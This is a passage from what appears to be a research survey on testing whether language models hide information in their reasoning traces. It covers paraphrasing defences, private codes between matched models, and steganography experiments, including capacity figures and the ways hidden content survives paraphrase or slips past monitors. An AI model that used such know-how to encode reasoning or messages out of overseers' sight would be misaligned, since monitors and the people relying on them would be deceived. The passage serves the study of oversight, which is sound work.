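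In a transplant test, model families correspond to populations and questions correspond to individual plants. The 5,000 problems in the Gemma and Llama study give a precise estimate for those two families, but they count as only one comparison when testing whether related models generally read each other better.

With k families, each supplying one writer and one reader, there are k² scores. Fitting the average, the writers, the readers and the family effect uses up 2k of them, so k² − 2k remain for judging how well the model fits. Two families leave none. If unexplained differences between pairs have a standard deviation of σ, the family effect has a standard error of σ/√(k − 1). The last column below assumes that σ is 3 points, which is only an illustration:

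| Families | Scores | Left for checking the fit | Smallest significant effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0 | cannot be tested |
| 3 | 9 | 3 | 6.7 points |
| 4 | 16 | 8 | 4.0 points |
| 5 | 25 | 15 | 3.2 points |
| 6 | 36 | 24 | 2.8 points |

Four families and about 1,000 questions would be a reasonable minimum for finding an effect as large as the one for Qwen on MATH. Finding an effect of 2 points would take more than six families at this level of variation, however many questions each pair answers. Once the error from the questions is well below the variation between pairs, the tester should spend any remaining budget on more families with separate starting weights and no known common source of distilled traces.

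## Paraphrasing the reasoning before it is read

When a related reader gains more from a trace than an unrelated one does, the advantage may come from shared notation or phrasing. A tester can check this by having another model reword the trace before the readers see it. Their agreement with the writer should fall if it depends on the wording, but barely change if it depends on the meaning.

A paraphrase of the bakery trace might read:

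> Four small bags would hold 24 rolls. Anna has 8 more than that, and the total goes up by 4 each time a large bag replaces a small one. Dividing 8 by 4 therefore gives the number of large bags.

The numbers and steps are the same, so a competent reader should still answer "two". The paraphrase would probably remove any signal in the original punctuation or in the choice of the word "swapping".

### Choosing and instructing the paraphraser

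The paraphrasing model should be unrelated to the model that wrote the reasoning, since a related model might reproduce the phrases that the tester wants to remove. It should also be unrelated to the models that read the reasoning, because it adds its own typical wording. If a Qwen model rewrites the traces, the new wording may be easier for a Qwen reader than for a Llama reader.

Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models from Hiding Their Reasoning*, add that the paraphraser should be too weak to read a hidden message and carry it into the paraphrase. They mostly used GPT-3.5-Turbo to rewrite GPT-4's answers. But a weak model may struggle to paraphrase long texts. *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?*, a 2025 post from Anthropic, reports using the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet because it was very hard to get Claude 3.5 Haiku to do this.

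The tester must also decide whether the paraphraser sees the question. Lanham and colleagues withheld it so that the paraphraser had no incentive to produce reasoning that solved the problem. Roger and Greenblatt tried both versions. With the question, a paraphraser can recognise irrelevant details and omit them, which leaves fewer places to hide a signal. It can also correct the writer's mistakes. In one of their examples, about drawing cards, the writer multiplied 1/52 by 1/4 and got 1/20. The paraphraser, which had the question, corrected this to 1/208.

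That correction is arithmetically right, but it would spoil a transplant test. A reader of the paraphrase would probably answer 1/208, and the tester would record a loss of agreement that had nothing to do with wording. Correcting errors also removes the matching wrong answers, which are the best evidence that a reader used the trace. Withholding the question from the paraphraser prevents some corrections. If the bakery trace says that four small bags hold 20 rolls, a paraphraser that doesn't know the size of the bags can't tell that the number should be 24. It could still have corrected the card calculation, because both fractions were in the text.

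How much the paraphraser changes depends on its instructions. Lanham and colleagues asked for exactly the same information in different wording. Roger and Greenblatt also asked for a different format. In Anthropic's experiment, the paraphraser followed rules for a standard style and ran at a high temperature, so that its choices varied from one trace to the next.

Standardising and randomising matter because a consistent substitution can preserve a pattern. Suppose the writer uses a numbered list before an equation and a bulleted list before anything else. If the paraphraser always swaps the two kinds of list, bulleted lists now come before equations, so the type of list still predicts what follows. That link disappears if the paraphraser always uses bullets or chooses between the two at random. A tester can run both a light and a heavy rewrite to see whether the heavy one reduces agreement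 further.

### Checking the rewritten traces

If a paraphrase changes the content of the reasoning, a drop in agreement may not be due to the wording, so the tester should check the paraphrases for changes in content before giving them to any reader.

Length is the easiest thing to check. Anthropic discarded every paraphrase that was 25% shorter or longer than its original, which removed about a tenth of them. It also discarded the matching originals, so both versions covered the same set of problems. For mathematics, a script can also check that every number in the original appears in the paraphrase and flag any new ones. A new number suggests that the paraphraser did some of the calculation.

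Neither check detects a change of meaning. In one of Anthropic's printed examples, the writer correctly finds that the cosecant of 330° is −2, then says "Actually, hang on" and decides to check the computation. The paraphrase has "This is wrong" at that point. The style rules probably caused this, since "This is wrong" appears throughout the paraphrases. A reader of that version might abandon a correct answer, so someone needs to compare a sample of the paraphrases with the originals.

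A tester can check whether the paraphraser solves problems itself by planting errors in some traces and counting how many survive. Roger and Greenblatt used a different check on a set of algebra questions, comparing GPT-3.5-Turbo's paraphrases of GPT-4's solutions with solutions that GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote from scratch, some of them with GPT-4's final answer as a hint. A GPT-4 judge preferred the paraphrases, which kept almost all of GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5-Turbo. The paraphraser was therefore using the original text and not just answering the question again.

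A paraphrase can also omit a stated answer. Lanham and colleagues print a trace that ends by naming choice (C) as correct, and a paraphrase of it that ends with a general remark about light and sound. If agreement fell after that change, it would probably be because the reader had no answer to copy. The tester should delete stated answers before paraphrasing, so that neither the trace nor the paraphrase contains them.

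A test that changes the layout of the reasoning as well as its wording should include a control that changes only the layout. When Anthropic had a model divide its reasoning into marked blocks, the model's accuracy on mathematics problems fell by 7% before any paraphrasing.

### Combining paraphrases with the reader comparison

Even a careful paraphrase will cost every reader something, through small errors or an awkward style. Comparing a related reader with an unrelated one helps separate that general cost from the loss of a shared convention. These figures are invented:

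| Reader (invented) | Agreement with original trace | Agreement with paraphrase | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related | 80% | 70% | −10 points |
| Unrelated | 68% | 66% | −2 points |
| Gap between readers | 12 points | 4 points | −8 points |

After paraphrasing, the unrelated reader loses 2 points and the related reader loses 10. If paraphrasing does the same general damage to both readers, the related reader's other 8 points depend on both the original wording and that reader's relation to the writer.

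The remaining 4-point gap could come from a higher no-trace baseline, greater ability or shared habits of thought, which a paraphrase leaves in place. A difference in no-trace baselines affects the 12-point and 4-point gaps equally, so it cancels out of the 8-point difference between them.

The gap can also narrow because the unrelated reader improves. Suppose the related reader stays at 80% and the unrelated one rises from 68% to 76%. The gap again shrinks by 8 points, but this time the original wording was lowering the unrelated reader's score. This could happen if the trace contained "sw +4" and the paraphraser correctly replaced "sw" with "swap". Because the change in the gap is the same in both cases, the tester should report all four scores.

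If the test uses traces from only one writer, the related reader might be more sensitive to wording in general. To check this, the tester can have both readers also read original and paraphrased traces from a writer in the second family, then apply the family-effect formula once to the originals and once to the paraphrases. The difference between the two results is the part of the family effect that depends on wording.

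Given the scores in the table, it would take about 1,000 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting an 8-point change in the gap at the 5% significance level, if the four scores were independent. In practice, it would probably take fewer.

### Early experiments

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues used paraphrasing to test whether the phrasing of a model's reasoning contains hidden, useful information. They tested an assistant model with 175 billion weights on eight multiple-choice benchmarks, with 100 traces for each question. A paraphraser rewrote the first sentence of a trace, then the first two, and so on. Each time, the model continued from the rewritten text and gave an answer. The researchers did not paraphrase whole traces because the last sentences nearly always state the answer.

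The assistant was about as accurate after paraphrased openings as after the original ones on almost every benchmark. Lanham and colleagues also found that the longer the paraphrased opening, the more often the assistant reached its original answer. This rise was mostly steady, with slight exceptions in the longest traces on the algebra and logic benchmarks. If the assistant had been relying on a code in the wording, a paraphrase that stopped halfway would have garbled the message and forced it to start again, so paraphrasing a longer opening would have brought it no closer to the original answer.

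The same model wrote and read the reasoning, so this experiment had a good chance of showing any large advantage that phrasing gives related readers. But paraphrasing can lower accuracy only where the reasoning had raised it. On the algebra questions, reasoning raised accuracy from 28% to 43%. On the other seven benchmarks, its effect ranged from a loss of 4.7 points to a gain of 4.4, so even a paraphrase that destroyed the reasoning would have changed accuracy little. Most of the evidence therefore comes from one benchmark and one model, and that model predates the reinforcement learning that produces today's long reasoning traces.

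Roger and Greenblatt first showed that a model can learn to rely on wording. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo so that its choice of opening sentence encoded an intermediate result, then gave it political questions from users whose views it had to infer. Its answers matched the user's views 80% of the time, compared with 54% without any reasoning. Opening sentences chosen at random gave no improvement. The model did not learn to use the code accurately in two of the six training runs, even though its training examples demonstrated it.

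They then measured how much hidden information survives paraphrasing. In each trial, an encoder answered a question while hiding a random message of n bits in the answer. A paraphraser rewrote the answer, and a decoder that knew the scheme tried to recover the message. If f is the share of messages that the decoder recovered perfectly, the estimated capacity in bits is

C = n − f log₂(1/f) − (1 − f) log₂((2ⁿ − 1)/(1 − f))

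The first term is the uncertainty about the message before decoding, and the other two subtract the uncertainty that remains afterwards. C equals n when the decoder always recovers the message and 0 when it succeeds only as often as chance. With a 4-bit message, which has 16 possible values, a decoder that succeeds half the time gets about 1 bit. The formula counts partial recovery of a message as complete failure, so it underestimates the capacity in those cases. Two other ways of estimating the capacity led to similar conclusions.

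Roger and Greenblatt tested several schemes for hiding information in answers to 256 general instructions and 254 algebra questions. They considered these schemes stronger than anything current models were likely to develop. Some schemes hid many bits in the original answers, but after paraphrasing, almost all of them carried less than 2 bits per answer, or about 3 bits per kilobyte of text. Paraphrasing did little harm to the algebra answers but lowered the scores of the general answers by 8%.

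The exceptions mostly involved content the paraphraser had no reason to change. In one story, it kept a town's meaningless name because the name looked like part of the plot. An odd variable name or an invented label in a trace could survive the same way.

Roger and Greenblatt conclude that a limit of 3 bits per kilobyte would make encoded reasoning mostly useless, because a model would need far more to hide a long chain of steps. That limit is less reassuring for a transplant test, where the final answer alone would be enough to produce agreement. A choice among four options takes 2 bits and an AIME answer between 0 and 999 takes about 10, so a few kilobytes of paraphrased text could in principle carry either one. The reading model would still need to know the encoding scheme, so this possibility calls for a separate check for hidden codes.

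### Training a model on paraphrased reasoning

Anthropic's *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* applied the idea to a reasoning model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrased 10,000 correct traces that an early checkpoint of Claude 3.7 Sonnet had written for mathematics problems. One copy of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's base model trained on the original traces and another on the paraphrases. Each then attempted 1,500 problems from the MATH benchmark, writing its own reasoning from start to finish.

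The two copies had nearly the same accuracy, and each score had a standard error of about one percentage point. If the original traces had helped mainly through their exact phrasing, the copy trained on paraphrases should have done much worse. Smaller base models were less accurate overall but showed little difference between the two kinds of trace. Accuracy was slightly lower when the paraphraser rewrote the traces in separate pieces, which made the style less consistent.

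Two further baselines show that the reasoning mattered. Models trained on an empty trace did poorly, and so did models that counted from 1 to 3,000 before answering. In another experiment, deleting 5% of the words at random lowered accuracy slightly, and deleting 20% lowered it much more. Accuracy fell by about the same amount for original and paraphrased traces, so the drop may only mean that broken text is hard to learn from.

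In the forum discussion, the author estimates an upper limit on the effect of phrasing. If paraphrasing broke at least a fifth of any link between phrasing and answers, phrasing could account for at most five times the observed gap in accuracy, or about 7 points. Reasoning as a whole added more than 50 points. The author calls the argument a rough sketch, because a small amount of visible reasoning might account for most of those 50 points. The one-fifth figure is also a judgement from reading the paraphrases. By the same argument, a 5-point gap in a future model would be very concerning, because phrasing could then account for up to 25 points.

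The problems were all mathematical, and the original model could reason at length. A commenter pointed out that a model may have no incentive to compress or hide its reasoning unless training penalises long traces. The author replied that users could control the length of this model's traces, and agreed that the experiment would be worth repeating with less space for reasoning.

The experiment was also not a transplant test, because no reader received a paraphrase in its prompt and the base model could adapt to the new style during training. The result is evidence that this checkpoint's mathematical reasoning worked mostly through its meaning, but a related reader could still follow the original phrasing more easily.

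### A score for sensitivity to wording

Agreement only records whether the reader's answer changed. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, use a finer measure based on how probable the answer is. They let a model write a trace and an answer, then calculate the probability that the model gives to the same answer after the original trace (p_orig) and after a paraphrase (p_para). Paraphrasability is

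Para = (log p_para − log p_orig) / −(log p_para + log p_orig)

A score near 0 means paraphrasing made no difference. The score approaches −1 if the answer becomes almost impossible after paraphrasing, and is positive if paraphrasing makes the answer more probable.

To test the measure, Liu and colleagues trained three copies of OLMo-3-7B-Think, each to have a different fault. They trained the first to write its reasoning in a fixed substitution code. They trained the second to write about an unrelated problem before giving the right answer, so that any useful work had to happen inside the model. They gave the third the answer in its prompt and trained it to justify that answer. Each copy trained on 5,000 examples of each of three puzzle types. The researchers chose puzzles that another model, Qwen3-4B, solved 15% to 18% of the time without reasoning and at least 92.5% of the time with it.

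They also used two related measures. Necessity compares the answer's probability with and without the trace, and substantivity compares the original trace with an irrelevant one. These are the results they expected:

| Model | Necessity | Paraphrasability | Substantivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | Positive | Near 0 | Positive |
| Writes in code | Positive | Negative | Positive |
| Writes about something else | Positive | Near 0 | Near 0 |
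| Justifies a given answer | Near 0 | No prediction | No prediction |

During training, the scores mostly moved as expected, and paraphrasability best identified the coded model. But that signal was clearest early and tended to fade later, especially on one of the puzzles. Liu and colleagues also found it hard to teach the code without losing accuracy.

Paraphrasing isn't enough on its own because, as the table shows, a healthy model and one that writes about something else should both score near 0. In a transplant test, a paraphrase also won't affect a reader that ignores the trace, so the tester should first confirm that the original trace raised agreement above the no-trace baseline.

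The formula can also make small changes look large, as these invented probabilities show:

| Probability with original | Probability with paraphrase | Paraphrasability |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | −0.67 |
| 90% | 80% | −0.36 |
| 50% | 30% | −0.27 |

The fall from 99% to 95% gets the worst score because both logarithms are close to zero and the formula divides by their sum. Testers who use the measure should also report the probabilities.

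The coded models' average scores were small. With GPT-4o-mini as the paraphraser, the average was −0.048, equivalent to a fall from 50% to about 47%. Two settings with Gemini 2.0 Flash gave −0.037 and −0.020. The standard deviations ranged from 0.043 to 0.059, so many individual traces probably scored zero or above. The measure may therefore work as an average over many traces but not for judging a single one.

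Liu and colleagues had the model that wrote the trace also read it. A tester could instead calculate p_orig and p_para for a related reader and an unrelated one, using the writer's answer each time. This would detect shifts too small to change an answer, but it requires access to the readers' probabilities.

### Objections to the paraphrase test

A paraphrase is supposed to preserve meaning, so anything the writer conveys through meaning will survive. That includes ordinary habits shared by a model family, such as solving every puzzle of a certain type by the same method and leaving out the same step. It could also include a deliberate signal. Roger and Greenblatt give the example of a writer whose choice of illustration for an abstract idea might carry information. A weak paraphraser may be unable to replace that illustration with a different one. Zhou and May (2026) found in *Conceptual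 Steganography* that hidden content can survive ordinary paraphrasing better when it doesn't depend on particular words.

In the Anthropic discussion, a commenter described a related case in which a model uses reasonable-looking arguments to reach an answer it already favours. Paraphrasing would leave those arguments intact. The author was more worried about signals in meaning than in phrasing, but guessed that current models use equally little of both.

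Comparing readers partly addresses this. If related readers recognise a signal in the meaning and unrelated ones don't, some of the gap will remain after paraphrasing, as 4 points did in the invented example. The tester can't tell from the remaining gap alone whether the cause is a signal, a shared habit or a difference in ability. A drop after paraphrasing is also ambiguous, because paraphrasing could disrupt either linguistic drift or steganography, which *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) lists as separate forms of encoded reasoning.

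Another objection is that a paraphraser from the same model family may preserve that family's habits. One commenter suggested that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which rewrote another Claude model's reasoning in the Anthropic experiment, might already have learned the same hidden conventions and kept them unnoticed. The author agreed that the choice of paraphraser was not ideal and wanted to see results with others, but would have been very surprised if the older model could recognise and preserve such conventions.

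Using a second paraphraser is the obvious remedy. Liu and colleagues did this and got similar scores with paraphrasers from OpenAI and Google. Neither came from the same family as the OLMo writer, though, so the result doesn't show what a paraphraser from that family would preserve. A tester could have one paraphraser from the writer's family and one from outside it rewrite the same traces. If the related reader keeps its advantage only with the first, the two paraphrasers treat some family convention differently. The tester should give the readers both sets of traces under the same conditions and apply the same content checks to each.

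Finally, a model trained while a paraphraser keeps rewriting its reasoning might adapt to the paraphraser, because training will reward whatever still works after the rewrite. The model might learn to put everything it needs into plain meaning, which would be a good result. It might also learn to use features that this particular paraphraser tends not to change. A commenter on the Anthropic post suggested training Claude this way so that it would get used to the interruptions. When discussing a similar design, the author warned that a model could learn a paraphrased version of the code.

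Roger and Greenblatt avoid this problem by assuming that the defender trains the paraphraser after the writer's weights are final. A transplant test can follow the same order, with a paraphraser that played no part in the writer's training. If a developer has used paraphrasing during training, the tester should paraphrase with a different model and different instructions, because good results with the familiar paraphraser may not carry over to a new one.

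## Checking for a code that only a matched reader can use

Some hidden content can survive paraphrasing, so a tester who suspects a private code has to change the reader as well as the text. If a trace carries a code, a reader with the key should gain more from the trace than an equally able reader without the key.

### Three kinds of hidden content

*Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) separates three things a model might do. In steganographic messaging, it hides information it already has inside ordinary text. In encoded reasoning, it works through a problem in a form that others can't read, without disguising that the text is encoded. In steganographic reasoning, it works through one problem in text that appears to be about another. Many researchers use "encoded reasoning" more broadly, so the names "hidden message",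 "open code" and "hidden reasoning" are less confusing. For example, in 2025 Skaf and colleagues described models that changed how they reasoned when trained against a monitor. They called the result steganographic, but Schulz and colleagues class it as an open code.

In the bakery example, a hidden message would be a normal argument about bags, with punctuation that also spelled out "two". An open code would be a string of symbols in which the writer counted the swaps. Hidden reasoning would be a paragraph about the history of bread that also encoded a running count of Anna's rolls.

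Overseers worry most about hidden reasoning because a model could use it to plan something harmful in a trace that looks innocent. In a transplant test, though, a hidden message alone is enough to mislead the tester. It works like answer leakage, except that a filter for stated answers won't catch it.

Hard questions offer some protection against a hidden code, because the model writing the reasoning can encode only an answer it already has. If it needs to write out the steps to solve a question, it must either write them openly, where any reader can follow them, or encode the steps too.

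### What makes a reader matched

A reader can be matched to a writer through an agreed code, joint training or common weights. An agreed code is a rule, such as the schemes that Roger and Greenblatt gave their decoders. Any reader given the rule can use it, so a Llama model could decode a Qwen model's message. In joint training, the writer and reader adapt to each other, even if they come from different model families. With common weights, a reader might interpret an odd phrase as the writer used it because the same weights produced the phrase.

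Only joint training and common weights make relatedness itself the key. A tester can look for each kind of match in a different way:

| Source of the match | What the reader needs | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed code | The rule | An unrelated reader succeeds once it has the rule |
| Joint training | A history of learning with the writer | The reader's advantage grows during that training |
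| Common weights | The writer's weights, or nearly the same ones | A copy of the writer has an advantage without the rule or any joint training |

### Training a model to answer from its own traces

The pressure towards a private code is strongest in joint training, which rewards any text the partner model can use, whether or not other readers understand it. Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues trained models under this kind of pressure and then tested the traces on other readers (*Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, 2024, revised March 2026).

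In their method, Markovian training, a model reads a question and writes a trace of limited length. The researchers then take the question away, and the same weights have to predict the answer from the trace alone. The reward is

R = ln π(answer | trace) − ln π′(answer | trace′)

Here π is the probability that the model in training assigns to the correct answer after reading its own trace. The terms with a prime come from a frozen copy of the original model, which writes and reads its own trace. If the model in training assigns the correct answer a probability of 60% and the frozen copy assigns it 20%, the reward is ln 3, or about 1.1.

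The model writes several traces for each question, and training reinforces those that received above-average reward. Training also adjusts the weights directly to make the answer more probable given the trace, so the model learns to write and read traces at the same time.

This reward doesn't require anyone else to find the answer in the trace. Viteri and colleagues acknowledge that a model could in principle earn it by using a code. They add a penalty for traces that the original model would have been unlikely to write, and argue that ordinary reasoning is easier to learn in training than an artificial encoding.

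With Llama 3.1 8B, Markovian training raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, from 19.6% to 57.1%. A version that could still see the question when it answered reached 63.3%, so the traces contained most of what the model needed. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, accuracy rose from 36.1% to 79.9%, about the same as the 78.6% reached by the version that could see the question.

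Viteri and colleagues then damaged the traces, for example by deleting or replacing random parts. On average, the Markovian model's score fell 25 percentage points more than the other version's on ARC-Challenge and about 5 points more on GSM8K. The model evidently relied on its traces, but deleting parts of them would also lower its score if they were written in a private code.

Another of their comparisons bears more directly on joint training. When they left out the direct adjustment that teaches the model to read its traces, accuracy on GSM8K was 62.2%, higher than with it, so the gain there evidently didn't require that adjustment. But the model still used the same weights to write and read the traces, so it could have adapted to its own text in other ways.

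### What GPT-2's gains can show

Viteri and colleagues gave Llama's GSM8K traces from throughout training to Mistral, Phi-3.5 Mini and GPT-2, all from other developers. As Llama's reward rose, its traces also became more useful to these three models for predicting the correct answer. The researchers found the same pattern when Llama read Mistral's traces on a task of continuing Wikipedia articles.

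Viteri and colleagues emphasize the result for GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019 that should not be able to decode sophisticated steganography. Because GPT-2 also gained from reading the traces, they conclude that the traces contain reasoning in natural language rather than encodings specific to Llama.

GPT-2 shares no weights with Llama and never trained with it, so its gains show that some of the trace's content is plain enough for an outsider to use. But the same trace can also contain a private signal that GPT-2 misses. The gains rise together, but that doesn't rule out such a signal, because one curve can still rise five times as far as the other.

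GPT-2 may also have gained by copying answers from the traces. The paper prints two mathematics traces from late in training, and both state the final answer, one in the words "The answer is 761". The untrained model's traces on the same two questions stop before reaching an answer. If these examples are typical, training may have helped GPT-2 mainly by getting Llama to state a result before it ran out of space.

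The missing figure is the gap between the matched reader's gain and an unmatched reader's gain, measured after removing stated answers. Viteri and colleagues show the gains as curves and don't report the gap. Comparing Llama with GPT-2 wouldn't be enough anyway, because GPT-2 would probably gain less from perfectly clear reasoning. A better comparison would include the original Llama model, as in these invented figures:

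| Reader (invented) | Rise in log-probability of the correct answer |
|---|---|
| Llama after joint training | 2.0 |
| Original Llama | 1.5 |
| Mistral | 1.4 |
| GPT-2 | 0.8 |

All four readers gain, but the original Llama, which started from the same weights as the trained model, gets only three quarters of the trained model's gain. The remaining quarter could come from a private code. It could also come from practice, because the trained model has learned to answer without seeing the question and the original hasn't. To tell which, a tester could train another copy of the original Llama to answer from an unrelated model's plain traces. If practice is the cause, this copy should gain as much as the trained model.

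If the original Llama and Mistral are equally able, shared weights could explain at most the 0.1 difference between them here. The larger drop to GPT-2 would probably be because it is a weaker reader.

This experiment would be fairly quick to run, since Viteri and colleagues have released their source code and each training run takes about ten hours. It should also include a pair known to use a code, because finding no gap means little unless the test can detect one. The copy of OLMo that Liu and colleagues trained to write in a substitution code would be a suitable writer and could also serve as the matched reader, with OLMo before that training as the unmatched reader.

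### Describing a model's activations in words

In another kind of joint training, some pairs of models did end up with text that people couldn't read. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for describing a model's internal representations in words. These representations are activations, long lists of numbers that the model computes while it processes text. One copy of the model, the verbalizer, receives an activation and writes a description of it. Another copy, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone.

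The descriptions are not chains of thought, but the verbalizer is a writer and the reconstructor is a closely matched reader. They start from the same model and train together. Their score is the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (variance of the activations)

A reconstructor that always guessed the average activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

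In some early runs, the descriptions degenerated into garbled text while the score kept rising. The reconstructor could evidently still use the text, though a person couldn't read it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoided this by first training both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. They also penalised the verbalizer for drifting too far from its starting style. The pairs typically scored 0.3 to 0.4 after training on the summaries and 0.6 to 0.8 after joint training. The descriptions remained readable, although the writing steadily got worse.

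The researchers then checked for a hidden code by changing the descriptions and measuring how much the score fell. Paraphrasing them, translating them into French and shuffling their bullet points each caused only a small drop, which didn't grow during training. Shortening them to two or three sentences reduced the score much more, but shortening also removes information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little evidence of a code in these runs, though they think enough further training would probably produce one.

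All these checks change the text but keep the same reconstructor. An auditing experiment provides some evidence about outside readers. In it, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigated a model with an implanted hidden motivation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that the agent uncovered the motivation in 12% to 15% of attempts when it could read the descriptions, and in less than 3% when it had only other tools. The agent hadn't trained with the verbalizer, so some of the content must be readable to an outsider, at least one from the Claude family. As with GPT-2, the result doesn't show what else the text carries.

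### When false descriptions work almost as well

A follow-up, *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026), shows how a description can pass a paraphrase test even when its claims are false. The researchers trained two pairs from Qwen2.5-7B. For the first pair, Claude wrote the initial descriptions as honest guesses about what the model might be representing. For the second, Claude tried to write only false statements. Another Claude model later judged whether the verbalizers' claims fitted the original text.

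| Initial descriptions | Score before joint training | Score after joint training | Plausible claims after joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest guesses | 0.61 | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| False statements | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.7% |

The second reconstructor did almost as well as the first, even though 99.3% of the claims it received were implausible. Paraphrasing might well leave its score unchanged, because rewording a false claim doesn't change what it claims. A person who took the descriptions at face value would learn mostly falsehoods.

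Joint training did remove text that didn't help the reconstructor. In another run, the researchers added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every initial description. The verbalizer stopped writing it within the first 100 of roughly 780 rounds of joint training. The pair seems to keep text that varies with the activation in a way that helps reconstruction, whether or not the text is true.

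The researchers offer two explanations for why false descriptions succeed. One is that the descriptions contain a few true details, which are enough for a good reconstruction. Even when Claude tried to write only falsehoods, it almost always quoted the last word of the original text correctly. A pair trained only on the final paragraph of honest descriptions, the part about that word, still scored 0.67.

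The other explanation is that the false claims vary with the original text in a regular way, and the reconstructor learns to interpret the pattern. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compare this to subliminal learning. They did not test this explanation directly, but one of their results fits it. Deleting false claims related to the original text harmed reconstruction more than deleting unrelated ones, although the results were noisy.

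An unmatched reader could help decide between these explanations. Any capable reader can use a correctly quoted word, but one that didn't train with the verbalizer shouldn't be able to decode a particular falsehood. Neither study reports trying a reader from another family. Such a reader would have to learn to turn descriptions into activations, and if it learned from the verbalizer's text, it might pick up the code as well. To avoid this, the tester should train it on ordinary summaries before giving it the verbalizer's descriptions.

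### How easily models learn to hide reasoning

Schulz and colleagues measured what models can do when someone deliberately teaches them to hide information. In the main test, a model answers an ordinary question while working through a separate calculation, and it must record the calculation's intermediate results in the way it writes the answer. In the hidden-message test, the prompt supplies those results, so the model only has to hide them. In the open-code test, the model writes the calculation in an unreadable format, with no ordinary question to answer. A monitor, GPT-5-mini, scores how suspicious each disguised answer looks.

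The researchers tried examples in the prompt, reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on correct examples. These are the main results for ordinary cover questions:

| Method | Hidden message | Open code | Hidden reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt, eight models | Several combinations of model and scheme accurate and inconspicuous | One model, GPT-5.5, did better than with no written reasoning | No model did better than with no written reasoning |
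| Reinforcement learning, one model | Nearly perfect in about 100 steps | Nearly perfect almost at once | 69% of intermediate results correct at step 760 |
| Fine-tuning, six models | 95% correct after 300 to 2,100 steps | 95% correct within 200 steps | 95% correct after 900 to 10,200 steps in six of eleven cases, not reached in five |

When hidden reasoning failed under the first two methods, the model usually recorded the first few results correctly and then did no better than chance. Schulz and colleagues think it worked out the early steps internally and only then wrote them down, which is a hidden message rather than hidden reasoning.

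Hidden reasoning was much easier when the ordinary task required many arbitrary choices. On one such packing puzzle, GPT-5.5 got 92% of the hidden problems right with only examples in its prompt, compared with 46% when it wrote no reasoning. The other eight models failed. Under reinforcement learning, a Qwen model with 35 billion weights recorded every result correctly within about twenty training steps. A much larger Qwen model learned to do so even when the researchers rewarded only its final hidden answer.

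The researchers changed one recorded result to check whether the successful models were using what they had written. Beyond the first few steps, no model recovered the true sequence. Most carried the error forward and the others lost track, which suggests that they had been reading their own hidden notes.

Schulz and colleagues find the results reassuring for people who monitor traces, since hidden reasoning is hard to learn in most settings. The results aren't reassuring for transplant tests, because the models readily learned hidden messages.

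### A comparison with meaningless filler

*NEST* (Karpov, 2026) tested whether models could hide information when given only a prompt. In the simpler test, 34 models from six families received a sequence of numbers and had to hide it in a natural answer to an everyday question. Many scored close to zero. Claude Opus 4.5 did best on sequences with four digits in total, hiding 92% of the numbers correctly and the whole sequence in 54% of attempts. On sequences of 16 digits, it hid only 29% of the numbers correctly. An AIME answer has at most three digits, so a model this good could often hide one if it already knew it.

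In the harder test, five models from Anthropic and OpenAI had to solve a problem and hide the solution at the same time. Karpov chose problems that each model could usually solve with written reasoning but not without it. The test covered 18 combinations of model and problem type, with 50 attempts at each.

Writing more text can help a model even if the text is meaningless, because the model does more computation before it answers. So, as a baseline, each model also wrote 400 full stops before answering. Karpov counted a hidden solution as a success only if it was correct, the monitor missed it, and the same model failed the problem both with the full stops and when answering directly. The success rate never exceeded 11%, and it was zero in most combinations.

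Karpov also compared hidden reasoning with the filler on the same problems. These are the numbers of problems on which only one of the two succeeded:

| Model | Only hidden reasoning succeeded | Only filler succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 128 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | 35 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 16 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9 | 18 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 11 | 14 |

Overall, the filler did better on 211 problems and hidden reasoning on 25, though more than half of the 211 came from Opus 4.6. The counts for GPT-5.4-mini are too close to show a difference. The filler condition was also easier, since a hidden solution had to get past the monitor while the model answered another question. The comparison shows that these prompts didn't give the models a useful way to reason in secret. It can't show what training might achieve, though Schulz and colleagues' packing puzzle suggests the effect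 can be large.

### Who decoded the hidden text

Both studies used readers other than the writer, but every reader had the encoding rule. In NEST, a program extracted the numbers, and a second model tried to decode the message using the encoding instructions. Schulz and colleagues also used a program as the reader when they supplied the scheme. These studies tested an agreed code, so they don't show whether a related model would have an advantage.

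One of Schulz and colleagues' experiments comes closer to the question. They trained a model to design its own scheme, and the same model decoded the text in a fresh conversation, using a description of the scheme. The model learned hidden messages and open codes quickly, but its performance on hidden reasoning stayed just above chance. The reader had both the description and the writer's weights, so either could have made the decoding possible.

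Adding a few readers would show whether decoding depends on the description of the code or on sharing the writer's weights. An unrelated model of similar ability could decode the same text with the description. If it did as well as the writer's copy, the description would be enough. The tester could then withhold the description from both. If only the copy still recovered the message, that would be evidence that decoding depended on shared weights. The copy would have to predate the training, because a trained copy might have learned the code along with the writer.

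## When the reader has been trained on the writer's reasoning

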